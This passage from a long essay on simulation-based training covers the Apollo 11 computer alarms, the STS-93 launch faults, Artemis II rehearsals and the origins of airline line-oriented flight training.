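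After either alarm, the software restarted itself. About a year before Apollo 11, MIT's programmers had been asked to make the computer able to switch off and on again during a landing without disrupting the landing. They added waypoints to the program, and after a restart each vital job resumed from its last waypoint. But if a restart made a job repeat the step of adding 1 to a number, the number would go up by 2. To prevent this, the programmers had the job store the sum in a separate location, register a waypoint, and only then copy the sum over the old number. The job could repeat the copy without changing the result.

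A restart also cleared the backlog. It kept only the newest copy of SERVICER and threw away the unfinished ones, along with nonvital jobs that the programmers had left unprotected. A crew could therefore keep flying through an alarm that sounded like a computer failure.

On Apollo 11, the computer ran short of memory because something was taking its time. The lunar module had a rendezvous radar for finding the command module after leaving the Moon, and the computer kept two counters for the angles of the radar's antenna. Changing a counter by one took 11.7 microseconds, during which the processor could do nothing else. An electrical fault drove both counters at their maximum rate of 6,400 pulses a second. In each second, the counters therefore took

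2 × 6,400 × 11.7 microseconds = 149,760 microseconds,

or about 15 percent of the available time. Eyles says that MIT assumed about 13 percent at the time, which matched what the computer had done. The difference may be due to the counters changing direction. Clint Tillman worked for Grumman, the company that built the lunar module, and in August 1969 he reported on a laboratory reproduction of the fault. Tillman (1969), in *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface*, estimated that slow reversals cost the counters about 15 percent of their pulses. This reduces the loss of computing time to just under 13 percent.

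Early in the descent, the computer had more than 15 percent of its processing time to spare. This margin fell to about 13 percent when the landing radar began measuring the distance to the ground, and to 10 percent or less when Aldrin called up a display that compared the radar's altitude with the computer's own estimate. The computer then had at most 0.2 seconds free out of every two, but the fault took about 0.26 seconds.

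Tillman's laboratory test supports Eyles's explanation over Adler's recollection that the core sets filled up with unnecessary jobs to process radar data. The run produced seven alarms, and Tillman recorded which job was requesting memory each time. All were legitimate jobs. He concluded that copies of SERVICER were piling up because the processor never had time to finish them.

### Five alarms on July 20

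The first alarm, a 1202, came 5 minutes and 16 seconds after the descent engine started, just after Aldrin had called up the altitude display. Armstrong, with some urgency, asked Houston for a reading on the alarm. In the back room, Garman checked his list and said "go." Russ Larson of MIT gave a thumbs-up and later admitted that he had been too scared to speak. Bales passed on the decision, and the astronaut Charlie Duke radioed the crew to continue. Bales had his own copy of the list under glass, but Garman found the entry faster, according to *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call* (Howell, 2019). Bales remembers having 10 to 15 seconds to decide. Eyles puts the time between the alarm and Houston's answer at half a minute.

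The second alarm, another 1202, came about 40 seconds after the first. Aldrin had opened the same display again, and he noticed the connection. Both times, the restart closed the display because the programmers had not protected it, which reduced the computer's load. Houston again said "go." About half a minute later, the engine throttled down exactly when it should have. That timing was a sensitive test of the guidance system, and Koos had told the controllers to look for this kind of evidence.

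More than three minutes passed without an alarm. At about 7,400 feet, the software entered a phase in which the crew could see the landing site and choose a different one. The extra calculations left less than 10 percent of the computer's time free, even without the altitude display. At 3,000 feet, the computer raised a 1201 alarm. Garman recalls shouting that it was the same type, and hearing Bales and then Duke repeat his words. In Spacelog's transcript, Duke tells the crew, "Same type. We're GO."

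Two more 1202 alarms followed within 40 seconds. At the second, the lunar module was 770 feet up and descending at 27 feet per second. The controllers said "go" both times. But the restarts now had no optional display to close, so the backlog built up again after each restart. A few seconds after the fifth alarm, Armstrong took over the steering to avoid a rocky crater. This also gave the computer less to do, and the alarms stopped.

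The controllers had applied their rule correctly, but what counted as "too often" was a matter of judgment. The last three alarms came 24 and then 16 seconds apart. If Armstrong had left the steering to the computer, the controllers might soon have had to decide how many restarts were too many. Garman told Smithsonian magazine that if the fault had taken 20 percent of the computer's time, it was not clear that the crew could have landed. Even after the laboratory test, Tillman found it hard to say how much overload the restarts could handle.

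The rehearsal had made the controllers faster, but it had not prepared the Apollo 11 crew. Scott and Irwin had flown it on July 5, and Armstrong and Aldrin had never seen the alarm in training, according to collectSPACE. Armstrong said afterward that they would normally have been studying the landing site during the last part of the descent. Instead, they gave most of their attention to clearing the alarms and checking that they could continue. Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11* quotes Michael Collins, who was orbiting in the command module and was still leafing through his checklist for the first code when he heard Houston's answer.

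### A fault that engineers had already seen

The crew's checklist called for the rendezvous radar to be on during the landing. Writers have given various explanations, but Eyles thinks the simplest is enough: the radar would be warm if the crew had to abort and find the command module. He also argues that the switch settings should have been harmless and that the real mistake was in a document written years earlier.

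The sensors on the radar's antenna ran on an alternating voltage at 800 cycles a second. The circuits that read the sensors compared their signals with another 800-cycle voltage, which was tied to the computer. The document required the two voltages to have the same frequency, but not to rise and fall together. If they were about a quarter or three quarters of a cycle apart, the readings did not correspond to any real angle, and the circuits kept changing the counters at close to full speed. This could happen even with the radar turned off, as long as its mode switch was in one of two positions. The gap between the voltages depended on exactly when the computer began sending its timing signal, so the same settings might have caused no trouble on another day.

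Engineers had found and documented this problem during launch-site tests of LM-1, the first lunar module to fly, but nobody corrected it. George Silver, an expert on the guidance system, had seen the radar circuits cause wild counter activity in those tests. He remembered this when he heard the alarms while watching the Moon landing on television at home. After more analysis by the MIT team, Silver reached its representatives in Houston the next morning, less than an hour before Armstrong and Aldrin were due to leave the Moon. The crew set the switch to its safe position for the ascent. On July 23, Eyles requested a software change to stop the counters from taking up computer time on later flights.

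Eyles gives a similar explanation for the engine shutdown on LM-1, which flew as Apollo 5. Kranz attributed that shutdown to a software error. Shortly before the flight, the engineers suspected a leaky valve, so they decided to let fuel into the engine later than usual. This made the engine slow to build up thrust, and the computer treated the delay as a failure and shut the engine down. The programmers could easily have set the computer to wait longer, but nobody had told them about the change.

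The supervisors were unlikely to come across the radar fault because they found their cases in planning meetings and mission rules, and this was a wiring problem in a test report. A simulator without the radar's circuits would not have produced it by accident either. Tillman's laboratory had no radar, so one of his colleagues imitated the signals with borrowed test equipment. The Apollo 11 software then produced the alarms in an otherwise ordinary simulated landing. NASA could have run such a test before the flight if someone had connected the LM-1 report with the landing checklist.

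The July 5 rehearsal therefore trained the controllers to respond to a symptom. Garman's description suggests that the trainers inserted errors that made the computer restart. During the actual landing, the restarts came from a continuous loss of computer time that nobody in Houston could explain. As with the two failed Saturn engines, it helped that the response did not depend on the cause. But training people to respond to a symptom works only if every likely cause calls for the same response.

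Allan Klumpp, who designed the landing guidance at MIT, later found an exception. If the loss of computer time was intermittent, the computer might resume an old copy of SERVICER that it had suspended while that copy was sending steering commands, and the old copy could then send the autopilot inappropriate commands. Klumpp had a fix ready for Apollo 13. This did not happen during Apollo 11's landing, but the controllers who said "go" did not know about the danger.

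### The restart button at MIT

MIT's engineers had been injecting restarts for a different purpose, to find software bugs. Their simulator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, combined a real guidance computer with copies of the cockpits, and its control panel had a button that restarted the computer. Eyles writes that they sometimes pushed it at random during a simulation, almost hoping for a failure that would lead them to another bug. Once the restart protection worked, the simulated flight always continued smoothly. At Grumman's laboratory, Tillman and his colleagues had also tested the LM-1 software with a heavy series of random restarts. Two analysts who looked at one of the runs concluded that the restarts had improved the control of the spacecraft.

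Random timing suits this kind of test. A restart can come at any moment, and a misplaced waypoint may cause trouble only if the restart falls between two particular instructions. Nobody can script that moment without already knowing where the mistake is. But random timing may take many attempts. Suppose a mistake matters during only one thousandth of a second in each two-second cycle. Each push of the button then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing it, and the engineers would need about 1,400 pushes for a 50% chance of finding it.

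The tests at MIT also gave NASA good reason to trust the restarts. Adler says the controllers knew the mission could go forward because MIT had tested the restarts so extensively. According to Monash Lens, Koos similarly argued in the debriefing that the operating system had never failed to preserve the critical data. If the restarts had been unreliable, his advice to ignore the alarms would have been negative training, and the rehearsal could have led the controllers to continue a landing they should have aborted.

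But the button could not have revealed the radar fault, because it varied when a restart happened, not how much computing time was available. MIT had tried to leave some time free in case an unknown fault consumed it, and in November 1968 it proposed a more thorough solution. The computer would let each SERVICER cycle last as long as its work required, instead of starting one every two seconds. The proposal did not win approval in January 1969. Eyles and his colleagues later built a version that could handle very large losses of computing time, but it never flew.

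### Whether Apollo 11 would have aborted

Monash Lens says Apollo 11 would almost certainly have aborted without the rehearsal. NASA says Garman's preparation and clarity under pressure prevented an abort. The participants were more cautious. Aldrin wrote that without Bales "we might not have landed," and Garman said that if Bales had called an abort, the crew might well have aborted.

Good evidence supports the claim. In the rehearsal fifteen days before the landing, the same guidance officer had faced the same kind of alarm under the same flight director, and had aborted. On July 20, he had only seconds to decide. The programmers listening in Cambridge recognized the first alarm immediately, but Eyles says events moved too fast for them to help. Little time also remained before launch for anything else to prompt a study of the alarms.

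Still, "almost certain" is too strong. Bales made his mistake in a simulator, on a day full of aborts, after weeks in which the supervisors had punished the team for waiting too long. He might have hesitated longer in flight, where an unnecessary abort would have meant losing the landing rather than sitting through an unpleasant debriefing. Larson was in the back room and could have recognized the alarm without Garman's list, and Garman already knew that the computer could survive some restarts. Armstrong might also have questioned an order to abort while the spacecraft was flying normally. The rehearsal probably made the difference, but no one can know how they would have acted without it.

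The crew could have survived an abort, and NASA would have tried again on a later mission. In American Spacecraft's *This Is Mission Control*, a manager responsible for the computer's software recalls thinking about this at the first alarm.

Apollo 11 also escaped a problem that no rehearsal had covered. Eyles's program for controlling the descent engine's throttle had to allow for a delay between a command and the engine's response. The official document gave the delay as 0.3 seconds, but Eyles allowed for only 0.2 because that seemed to work well enough in simulations. The engine's builders had since improved it, and the real delay was about 0.075 seconds, so the throttle was barely stable on Apollo 11 and Apollo 12. Engineers understood why only after both flights. Klumpp's analysis showed that if Eyles had used the official figure, the engine would have swung rapidly between minimum and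 maximum thrust. Eyles believes that Mission Control would have blamed the computer alarms and aborted the landing, though he invites others to check the mathematics. An abort would have followed the controllers' new rule, which told them to proceed only if nothing else seemed wrong.

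## Mission rehearsals from the Space Shuttle to Artemis II

The Space Shuttle was a reusable winged spacecraft that flew from 1981 to 2011. O'Neill writes in *Plan, Train, and Fly* that NASA's basic training methods hardly changed between Apollo and the Shuttle, though the simulators improved a great deal. The main Shuttle simulator had a fixed cockpit for practicing work in orbit and a moving one that gave the commander and pilot the feel of launch and landing. Both sent Mission Control the same kind of data as a real Shuttle.

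O'Neill, a former director of mission operations, says the goal was for the team never to face a situation in flight that it had not trained for in some manner. Harold Miller had a less ambitious goal for his Apollo supervisors, who wanted to force difficult decisions and did not try to predict failures. Nobody could rehearse every possible fault, so O'Neill's goal depends on how well practice with one fault prepares people for another.

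### Twenty failures in one ascent

By the late 1990s, Shuttle training was a specialty with its own career path. NASA assigned a lead simulation supervisor to each flight, and a standard template listed the types of training each crew would get. The supervisor's team could choose from a large library of malfunctions stored in the simulator's software. Some of these specialists later ran missions. In NASASpaceflight's *STS-93 at Twenty Years* (2019), a series of articles about one Shuttle flight, lead flight director Bryan Austin jokes that he always knew what would go wrong on a flight because he used to put the malfunctions in.

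The teams put many failures into a single run. John Shannon, the flight director for the launch of STS-93, told Sloss (2019) that a simulated ascent might contain "upwards of twenty failures." The Shuttle's main engines shut down about eight and a half minutes after launch, so twenty failures meant one every 25 seconds on average.

Shannon says the supervisors were trying to exercise every position in the control room. A single electrical fault would keep the electrical officer busy but leave most of the other controllers with little to do. By adding a computer fault, a leak and a bad engine sensor, the supervisors could train more of the team in the same eight minutes. The controllers also had to decide which problem mattered most and whether one fault made another more dangerous.

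### The launch of STS-93

The Shuttle *Columbia* lifted off at 12:31 a.m. on July 23, 1999, with five astronauts and the Chandra X-ray telescope. Its commander, Eileen Collins, was the first woman to command a Shuttle flight. Chandra and its rocket stage made *Columbia* very heavy, which limited what the crew could do if an engine failed.

Each of the Shuttle's three main engines had two computers, called controllers, and either one could run the engine. Three electrical circuits, called AC buses, powered the six controllers so that losing one bus would not stop any engine.

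The first fault occurred before liftoff. Technicians had plugged a faulty oxygen injector in the right engine with a gold pin. When the engine started, the pin shot out, dented the wall of the combustion chamber and tore open three of the 1,080 hydrogen-filled cooling tubes that formed the nozzle. The engine leaked hydrogen all the way to orbit. Shannon says that if five or six tubes had failed, the nozzle might have burned through, and the engine could have been lost.

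About five seconds after liftoff, a short circuit on one AC bus knocked out the main controller on the center engine and the backup on the right engine. The remaining controllers kept all three engines running. If another bus had failed in the first few minutes, one engine would have stopped, and Collins would have had to turn around and land back at the launch site, the trickiest abort the Shuttle was certified to fly. Because *Columbia* was so heavy, the crew had to wait almost three and a half minutes before they could reach a runway across the Atlantic on two engines, compared with two and a half to three minutes on most flights.

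The short first appeared as a warning about fuel cell chemistry, which Collins reported. That warning sometimes appeared at liftoff without cause. Shannon also noticed a water pump warning and listened in on the electrical officer's support team, who were already discussing the short. Another controller reported that two engine controllers had dropped out. Mission Control then asked the pilot, Jeff Ashby, to switch off the automatic monitoring of the AC buses, because a false reading might have disconnected a healthy bus and stopped one or two engines.

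The leak was harder to recognize. As the solid rocket boosters burned out, a controller saw that the right engine was running hot. The engine specialists suspected a nozzle leak, but not such a large one. Shannon mistakenly thought the trouble was in the center engine, because the short had cut off most of that engine's data.

The right engine used more oxygen than planned, and the supply ran low just before *Columbia* reached its target speed. Sensors shut the engines down 0.15 seconds early, leaving the Shuttle about 15 feet per second too slow. The crew made up the difference with a slightly longer engine burn later. The shortfall would have been much larger, but the short had happened to disconnect the more accurate of two pressure sensors on the center engine. The other sensor read slightly high, so the center engine used less oxygen, which almost canceled out the right engine's extra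 use.

### What the STS-93 crew and controllers had rehearsed

When Collins described the fuel cell warning and its tone to Sloss, she said the crew had faced the same failure in their final rehearsal, only days earlier. For a second, she felt as if she were back in the simulator. She did not say whether the rehearsal had also included the loss of two engine controllers.

The match between the rehearsed failure and the real one could easily be luck, as with the Apollo supervisors' matches, because a team that rehearses up to twenty failures per ascent will sometimes include one that resembles a real fault. The rehearsal may still have helped the crew.

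The response to the short is better evidence. Flight controllers trained to think ahead to "the next failure," and switching off the bus monitoring protected the engines from a failure that had not happened yet. Shannon also credits the rehearsals with teaching the team to communicate and to work with their support rooms. Training probably didn't save the flight, and Shannon doesn't claim it did. The engines' backup controllers had taken over before anyone in Houston could react, no second bus failed, and the oxygen problem was mostly resolved by luck.

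Rehearsals could not have found the causes either. Investigators traced the short to a wire whose insulation had worn through against a rough screw head. *Short Circuiting the Controller* attributes the damaged screw to overtightening. Shannon thinks the damaged screw had probably been there since *Columbia* was built, and that someone later stepped on the wiring. As for the pin, an independent review found that 19 of the 20 pins that had ever come out did so the first time the engine fired. NASA had not test-fired this engine after inserting the pin. A ground test would very likely have revealed the problem, while a simulated leak could only have prepared people to handle one.

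Shannon most remembered how a real launch differed from a rehearsal. In rehearsals, the Shuttle supervisors, like their Apollo predecessors, always left the team a way out. "Real life is not like that," he said. During the launch, two engines each had only one working controller left, and he could not be sure the team had a way out. He remembers it as a very long eight and a half minutes.

### Training for Artemis II

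In April 2026, Artemis II took people around the Moon for the first time since Apollo. The crew were Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and the Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen, and they were the first to fly in the Orion capsule. They had been training since June 2023.

NASA had to write the Artemis II crew's training course from scratch. In NASA's *Developing Artemis II Training* (2024), chief training officer Jacki Mahaffey explains that her team listed every task in the mission, from putting on the spacesuits to leaving the capsule after splashdown. They grouped the tasks into lessons, printed a page for each lesson, and laid the pages on the floor to work out the order. The backup astronauts, Andre Douglas and Jenni Gibbons, often tried classes before the main crew did.

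The early simulations were partly experiments. In NASA's *Artemis II* (2025), recorded that June, lead flight director Jeff Radigan said his team was still testing, for example, how often to call the crew. The team planned to work on accuracy and speed in the fall. Radigan said that aiming for speed first would only show them many ways that didn't work.

The published figures for the crew's simulations are rough. CBS News' *Inside Artemis II astronauts' rigorous training for their historic flight* reports that the crew and Mission Control had worked through dozens, and NASA's *I Am Artemis* mentions one that lasted 30 hours. By December 10, 2025, the launch team in Florida had reached its 23rd rehearsal of fueling the rocket and its 24th of the final countdown, according to NASA's *Artemis II 23rd Cryo Simulation and 24th Terminal Count Simulation* (2025). Some of these rehearsals ended with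 a decision not to launch. Other teams used manikins and a test capsule to practice recovering the crew at sea after an abort. KPRC's *Inside Artemis II* (2026) reports that the crew practiced flying Orion by hand and learned when to override its automatic systems.

Several groups created the failures. Lisa Voiles and her fellow trainers wrote scenarios that ranged from a failed sensor to a fire. Grace Lauderdale's team ran the Orion simulator. According to NASA, instructors sometimes asked for a malfunction the simulator could not produce, and her team had to find a way to create it. Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, also injected faults in its own closed-loop laboratory, but its purpose was to test the spacecraft's backup systems. This laboratory was also linked to Mission Control, according to Lockheed Martin's *Inside the Orion Integrated Test Lab*.

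### Four problems before the burn for the Moon

Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2* describes an integrated simulation that its reporter watched in June 2025. The controllers were approaching the engine burn that would send Orion from Earth orbit to the Moon and commit the crew to a journey of about nine days. Lauderdale's team had given them four problems to settle before the burn.

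One of Orion's four batteries appeared to be overheating. The controllers told the computer to ignore the temperature sensor and flipped a circuit breaker to see whether the battery would recharge. It recharged, so the reading was a false alarm. Orion could have operated on two batteries, but the flight director wanted to know how losing one would affect the engines.

The main engine was also losing the nitrogen that pushed propellant into it. The propulsion officer pointed out that the engine only had to fire once more and had enough nitrogen for that. The flight director asked what would happen if the crew later needed the engine to get home early. After more work, the propulsion officer concluded that the crew could still abort safely without it.

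The trajectory officers put the chance that a piece of space debris would hit Orion between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which the mission rules allowed. The last problem was a stuck valve that kept the team from checking how well the cabin removed carbon dioxide. The valve regained power shortly before the decision, and the reporter suspected that the simulation team had taken pity on them. The flight director approved the burn.

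Any of the four faults might have required stopping the mission, but once the controllers understood them, none did. The exercise therefore tested whether the team would abort too readily, as Gene Kranz's controllers had done before Apollo 11. The flight director's questions about later aborts were just as important, because a fault that was harmless during the burn could have become dangerous afterward.

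### The flight and its problems

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and splashed down off San Diego on April 10 (Lapointe and Dvorsky, *Artemis 2 Live Updates*). NASA called the mission "a huge success." By July the astronauts were back in Florida to see their capsule again (ABC News, *Artemis II astronauts reunite with their moonship 3 months after record-breaking flight*, 2026).

About 15 minutes before Artemis II's burn for the Moon, a warning indicated that the cabin was leaking air. Astronomy's *NASA Artemis 2 astronauts leave Earth for the Moon* reports that the crew began preparing themselves for an early return. Aviation Week's *Artemis II Crew Conducts Translunar Injection Maneuver* explains that controllers soon traced the warning to an air recirculation operation after the crew had exercised, and the burn went ahead. Dobrijevic (2026), in *'Cabin leak suspected'*, reports Glover's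 view that the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything, presumably because controllers would have had less time to find the cause.

As in the June simulation, the warning came just before this burn and turned out to be false. But the simulated fault involved a battery, and nothing in these accounts links the quick diagnosis to a particular rehearsal. Glover had also dealt with a false alarm on a flight in 2020. Just after his SpaceX capsule reached orbit, a cooling system warning appeared, and the only procedure for it was an emergency return to Earth. He noticed that other readings looked normal, his commander called the ground, and the warning proved to be a brief error.

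Orion also leaked helium, which pressurizes its propellant, about ten times faster than it had on the ground. NASA knew about the leak before launch and had accepted it. In Starlust's *Will the helium leak in Orion affect Artemis II's re-entry?*, a NASA official explains that after the burn for the Moon, Orion could have completed the mission without the helium. The propulsion officer in the simulation had made a similar argument about nitrogen, but NASA based its decision on what the mission needed, and that decision would have made sense without the rehearsal. On the first day, the crew and Mission Control also had to fix the toilet.

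The clearest use of emergency training came on the ground, when escaping gas displaced some of the oxygen near the capsule during a practice countdown with a fueled rocket. Douglas recalls in NASA's *Artemis II* (2026) that he and the team working there put on breathing gear and left, as they had practiced many times. On launch day they didn't need any of their escape procedures.

The flight is therefore weak evidence for most of the emergency training. The team flew a new spacecraft around the Moon and dealt calmly with small problems, but they never faced a fire or a real cabin leak. NASA has nevertheless kept the approach for Artemis III, whose crew began training in June 2026 for a flight planned for 2027. The main addition, according to NASA's *Artemis III Training* (2026), is that instructors can now play back a simulation and show the crew what they said and what was on their displays.

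### The cost of piling up failures

Real flights rarely have as many faults as a rehearsal. Owen's *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights* describes, among other events, an engine that shut down on the way to orbit and, on a separate mission, a pressure measurement that froze. Even STS-93, which had two serious faults at once, had fewer faults than a typical simulated ascent.

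In simulations with twenty failures in progress, Shannon could not listen to the support teams and had to concentrate on the crew and his own controllers. During the real launch, he had time to listen to the specialists' reasoning before they brought him a recommendation. These simulations taught him to ration his attention but gave him little practice in using the spare attention he would have on most flights.

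They may also give crews the wrong expectations. A controller who expects a new fault every 25 seconds does not have to stay alert through uneventful hours or wonder whether a lone warning is real. Artemis trainers did include false alarms, and a 30-hour simulation has room for quiet periods. But Hansen told CBS News that when things started breaking in the simulator, his reaction was, "Oh, come on." Rick Henfling, a flight director, told Smithsonian Magazine that the simulations were so intense that a real mission was almost a relief. Neither remark shows that the training harmed performance. Airline researchers have tested the effect of expectation directly by giving pilots the same emergency with and without warning.

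Supervisors can reduce the problem by varying the number of failures. NASA's crews and controllers have also repeated normal phases of flight to practice working together. For Artemis III, instructors run some simulations without Mission Control, such as those in which the capsule loses contact with Earth. Controllers would have nobody to talk to and no data to look at, so leaving them out means instructors don't need to invent extra faults to keep them busy.

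## Line-oriented flight training

Shuttle instructors crowded many failures into a few minutes. From the late 1970s, airline instructors increasingly did the opposite and spread a few problems over a session of several hours. In line-oriented flight training (LOFT), a full crew flies an ordinary trip in a simulator, from the paperwork before departure to the gate at the other end. ("The line" is airline slang for scheduled flying.)

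### Training by maneuver

Before LOFT, experienced pilots returned to the simulator to fly a fixed list of maneuvers. The list, in Appendix F of the US regulations, included steep turns, approaches to a stall and several kinds of instrument approach. Pilots knew what to expect because they could read the list and instructors normally announced each exercise as they set it up. The instructor graded each pilot's own flying, and the colleague in the other seat mainly assisted.

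This suited some skills, because a pilot could repeat an approach until it went right. But the pilot rarely had to notice that something was wrong, decide which problem mattered most, or deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake. ATA's *Line Operational Simulations* (1994), a working paper from the US airlines' trade association, attributes at least 70 percent of airline accidents and incidents over the previous twenty years to weak crew coordination, workload management and decision making. The figure is rough, because most accidents have several causes and investigators must choose which to stress. Even if the true share were half that, the old list left out much of what pilots needed.

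### The airline trials

Eastern Air Lines tried simulated trips in the late 1950s, in simulators with no motion and no outside view. It tried again in 1975, as Captain Berton Beach describes in *Line-Oriented Flight Training*. Crews flew three legs in four hours and saw a major fault in every system on the aircraft. Each pilot also flew at least four instrument approaches. The trainers shortened the distances between cities to fit everything in. The session was still the old list of maneuvers, spread over an imaginary trip. The FAA refused to exempt Eastern from Appendix F, and the airline put the idea aside for a while.

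Northwest Airlines got an exemption from some of the rules. According to *Line-oriented flight training*, an account of the Northwest program, active line pilots helped write the scenarios.

NASA researchers arrived at the same idea by accident, during an experiment on human error that they ran in an airline training simulator in 1975 and early 1976. John Lauber recalls in *Issues Related to Line-Oriented Flight Training* that none of the researchers was thinking specifically about training until the volunteers came out of the simulator. One captain called it the best training he had ever had. In October 1976, Lauber presented the research to an airline committee in Chicago, where he heard about the Northwest program, and the two groups began to exchange data.

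The FAA started to allow LOFT in 1978. By 1981, its guidance called for 3 hours and 20 minutes of LOFT in a four-hour session, which left 40 minutes for maneuvers.

### Ruffell Smith's 747 crews

Patrick Ruffell Smith, a British aviation physician, ran the NASA experiment and reported it in *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance, and decisions* (1979). Volunteer crews of three (a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer) flew a simulated Boeing 747 on a trip with two levels of workload. In the busier part, they left New York for London, and an oil problem forced them to shut down one of the four engines. They could not cross the Atlantic on three engines, so they had to choose an airport to land at, work out how much fuel to dump, and prepare for an approach in poor weather. A hydraulic system also failed, and a flight attendant kept asking for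 help at bad moments.

A trained crew could deal with any of these problems. But the number of errors varied greatly between crews, and the average rose in the busier part. One crew got its fuel calculation wrong by more than 100,000 pounds. The increase in errors was associated with how quickly the pilots noticed things and how many days had passed since their last flight, but not with the rise in their heart rates.

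Most of the errors came from how crews divided the work, and few from ignorance of the aircraft. Pilots made mistakes when a colleague interrupted a task or when one person had several urgent jobs at once. Lauber describes a captain who had always believed that he should take the controls in an emergency. In the simulator he learned that it was sometimes better to let the copilot fly while he handled more pressing matters.

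The crews were volunteers and all flew the same trip, so the results may not hold for other pilots or other emergencies. Ruffell Smith also did not test whether training improved crews' performance. He recommended developing training in "resource management and captaincy" that used realistic full flights, and testing whether it worked.

### Crew resource management

In June 1979, NASA held a workshop on cockpit resource management, later renamed crew resource management (CRM). CRM means making good use of everyone and everything that can help a crew, including cabin staff, air traffic controllers, checklists and the autopilot. CRM training teaches pilots to brief each other, divide tasks, keep track of the situation and speak up when they disagree with the captain.

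Airlines can teach CRM in a classroom, which ATA considers essential but of limited use by itself. LOFT lets crews practice CRM when they are busy and something has gone wrong. ATA also warns that good CRM can't make up for poor flying, and that even skilled pilots may be unsafe if they work together badly.

### The rules from the 1981 workshop

NASA and the airlines met again at a workshop in January 1981 to work out how to run LOFT. It produced *Guidelines for Line-Oriented Flight Training* in two volumes. Volume 1 is a handbook, and Volume 2 describes the programs of six American airlines.

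The crew flies a real route in real time. Trainers wanted pilots to behave as they would at work, and small details helped. At Eastern, the instructor called up flight plans and weather forecasts from the same computer that supplied real flights. In the 747 experiment, the researchers played recordings of controllers talking to other aircraft. The live controller had a clearly different voice, but crew members still sometimes asked, "Was that for us?" Switching on the simulator's motion also jolted the seats, and the researchers used this to imitate a clumsy tug driver pushing the aircraft back.

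Line-oriented scenarios run in real time, so they include quiet periods. The 747 crews, for example, had a long, uneventful climb after a hurried departure. Lauber asked the workshop whether such periods wasted expensive simulator hours or made the training more effective. The handbook called for some lulls, which give pilots practice in noticing a problem after a period of routine.

The instructor plays the controllers, the mechanics and the airline's dispatchers over the radio, but doesn't interrupt the crew. Lauber had watched instructors who couldn't resist pointing out mistakes, and each time it reminded the crew that they were in a simulator. If the crew makes a mistake, its effects last until the crew corrects it or the aircraft lands.

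Holdstock, a British Airways captain, objected to Beach that the instructor only checks the crew during the flight, and training has to wait for the debriefing. This criticism is fair, because a pilot who mishandles an approach in LOFT can't repeat it at once, and repetition is a good way to learn to handle an aircraft. Lauber saw a good case for keeping some of the old maneuvers, since pilots hardly ever fly steep turns or approaches to a stall with passengers aboard.

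The problems are few and believable. Lauber divided them into simple ones, such as an engine that fails to start properly, which the crew fixes and can forget, and complex ones, which affect the rest of the flight. He and his colleague Clay Foushee saw a complex one when a Boeing 727 crew lost an electrical circuit. The crew diagnosed the fault correctly, took care of the immediate items and flew on. But the same circuit powered the wing flap gauges, and the pilots had forgotten this by the time they reached their destination. When the gauges didn't move, they concluded that the flaps were stuck and used the backup system to extend flaps that were already coming down. They realized what had happened only when the captain noticed how much power the aircraft needed to stay in the air.

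Eastern's designers chose one fault to correct some pilots' habit of braking too gently when they had to abandon a takeoff. The habit arose after the airline told its pilots to go easy on the brakes to save money. Beach suggested simulating an abandoned takeoff at Washington National, where the view of the airport would show dramatically what happened to a crew that did not follow the standard procedure. He thought the cause should be a burst tire or a fire warning, because these were more likely than the failure of the most critical engine, the classic reason for abandoning a takeoff.

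Problems in line-oriented flight training usually have no single correct answer. ATA wanted problems that crews could manage in several reasonable ways, but not ones so severe that they led to a crash. NASA's simulation supervisors had followed a similar rule by leaving their teams a way out. The written procedure for a fault might cure it or only limit its effects. Some problems, such as choosing another airport when the weather closes the planned one, have no written procedure.

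This freedom makes a scenario harder to write, because the designer has to prepare for the decisions the crew is likely to make. If the script has too little detail, the instructor has to improvise. Eastern's instructors could drop a problem if time ran short but could not add one. Even when the script is detailed, an instructor playing the controller can use radio calls to steer the flight back toward the script, so the crew is not entirely free.

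After landing, the crew leads the debriefing. At several airlines, the captain spoke first and the instructor mainly asked questions. ATA recommended showing parts of a video recording and then erasing it. It also observed that crews were often harder on themselves than an instructor would have been.

Pilots are less likely to be frank if they can lose their jobs over a session. Lauber remembered heated arguments about this at an FAA seminar. Eastern told its crews that they could not pass or fail, partly so that they would not try to guess what the instructor wanted. Someone still had to decide whether a pilot needed more training. One airline ran its sessions so much like tests that its representative suggested calling them line-oriented check rides.

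### A winter flight from Seattle

ATA's main example is a winter departure from Seattle in a twin-engine airliner. The weather at the destination is barely good enough for a Category IIIa landing, in which the pilots see the runway only in the last seconds. Seattle's weather is good enough for takeoff but not for returning to land. The crew therefore has to choose a takeoff alternate, a nearby airport where it could land if an engine failed soon after departure. A captain who only skims the paperwork may not realize that an alternate is needed.

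The first fault is a small one, a valve in the wing's anti-ice system that sticks before departure. The pilots have to find out from the mechanics and the manuals whether they may leave with it. The answer depends on the weather, because the aircraft will be flying through icing. It may also affect how much fuel they can carry, because the aircraft is close to the maximum takeoff weight for the short runway. Anti-ice systems use hot air from the engines, which reduces thrust and can lower that maximum. Loading less fuel would save weight but leave less flying time for a diversion. If the crew waits for a repair, the deicing fluid on the wings may stop working and have to be reapplied.

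One engine then fails to start properly on the first try but starts on the second. The failure has no later effect, but it takes time and attention just when the pilots should be discussing the departure. ATA thought a productive exercise could in theory take place without the aircraft leaving the gate.

After takeoff, the aircraft levels off at 5,000 feet with rapidly rising ground to the southeast. The pilots should have discussed the terrain beforehand, and one of them should ask the controller for a higher altitude. A crew still preoccupied with the valve may stay at 5,000 feet without asking.

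An engine fails during the climb. The pilot flying the aircraft tells the other to work through the checklists, which secure the failed engine but do not restore it. The model crew heads for its takeoff alternate, Eugene, Oregon, about 200 nautical miles to the south. The aircraft cannot hold its normal cruising height on one engine, so the pilots need to know how far it will sink and how high the ground is below. It will also use more fuel per mile in the denser air. They calculate the time to Eugene, check the weather there, and tell the controller, the company and the cabin crew. They then fly an instrument approach on one engine and land on a wintry runway.

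In the old training, pilots also practiced flying and landing with a failed engine, but the instructor chose the airport and supplied the weather. In LOFT, what the crew did at the gate an hour earlier may make the engine failure easier or harder to handle. Different crews might also choose different airports, so the instructor has to be ready for that.

### Event sets and graded flights

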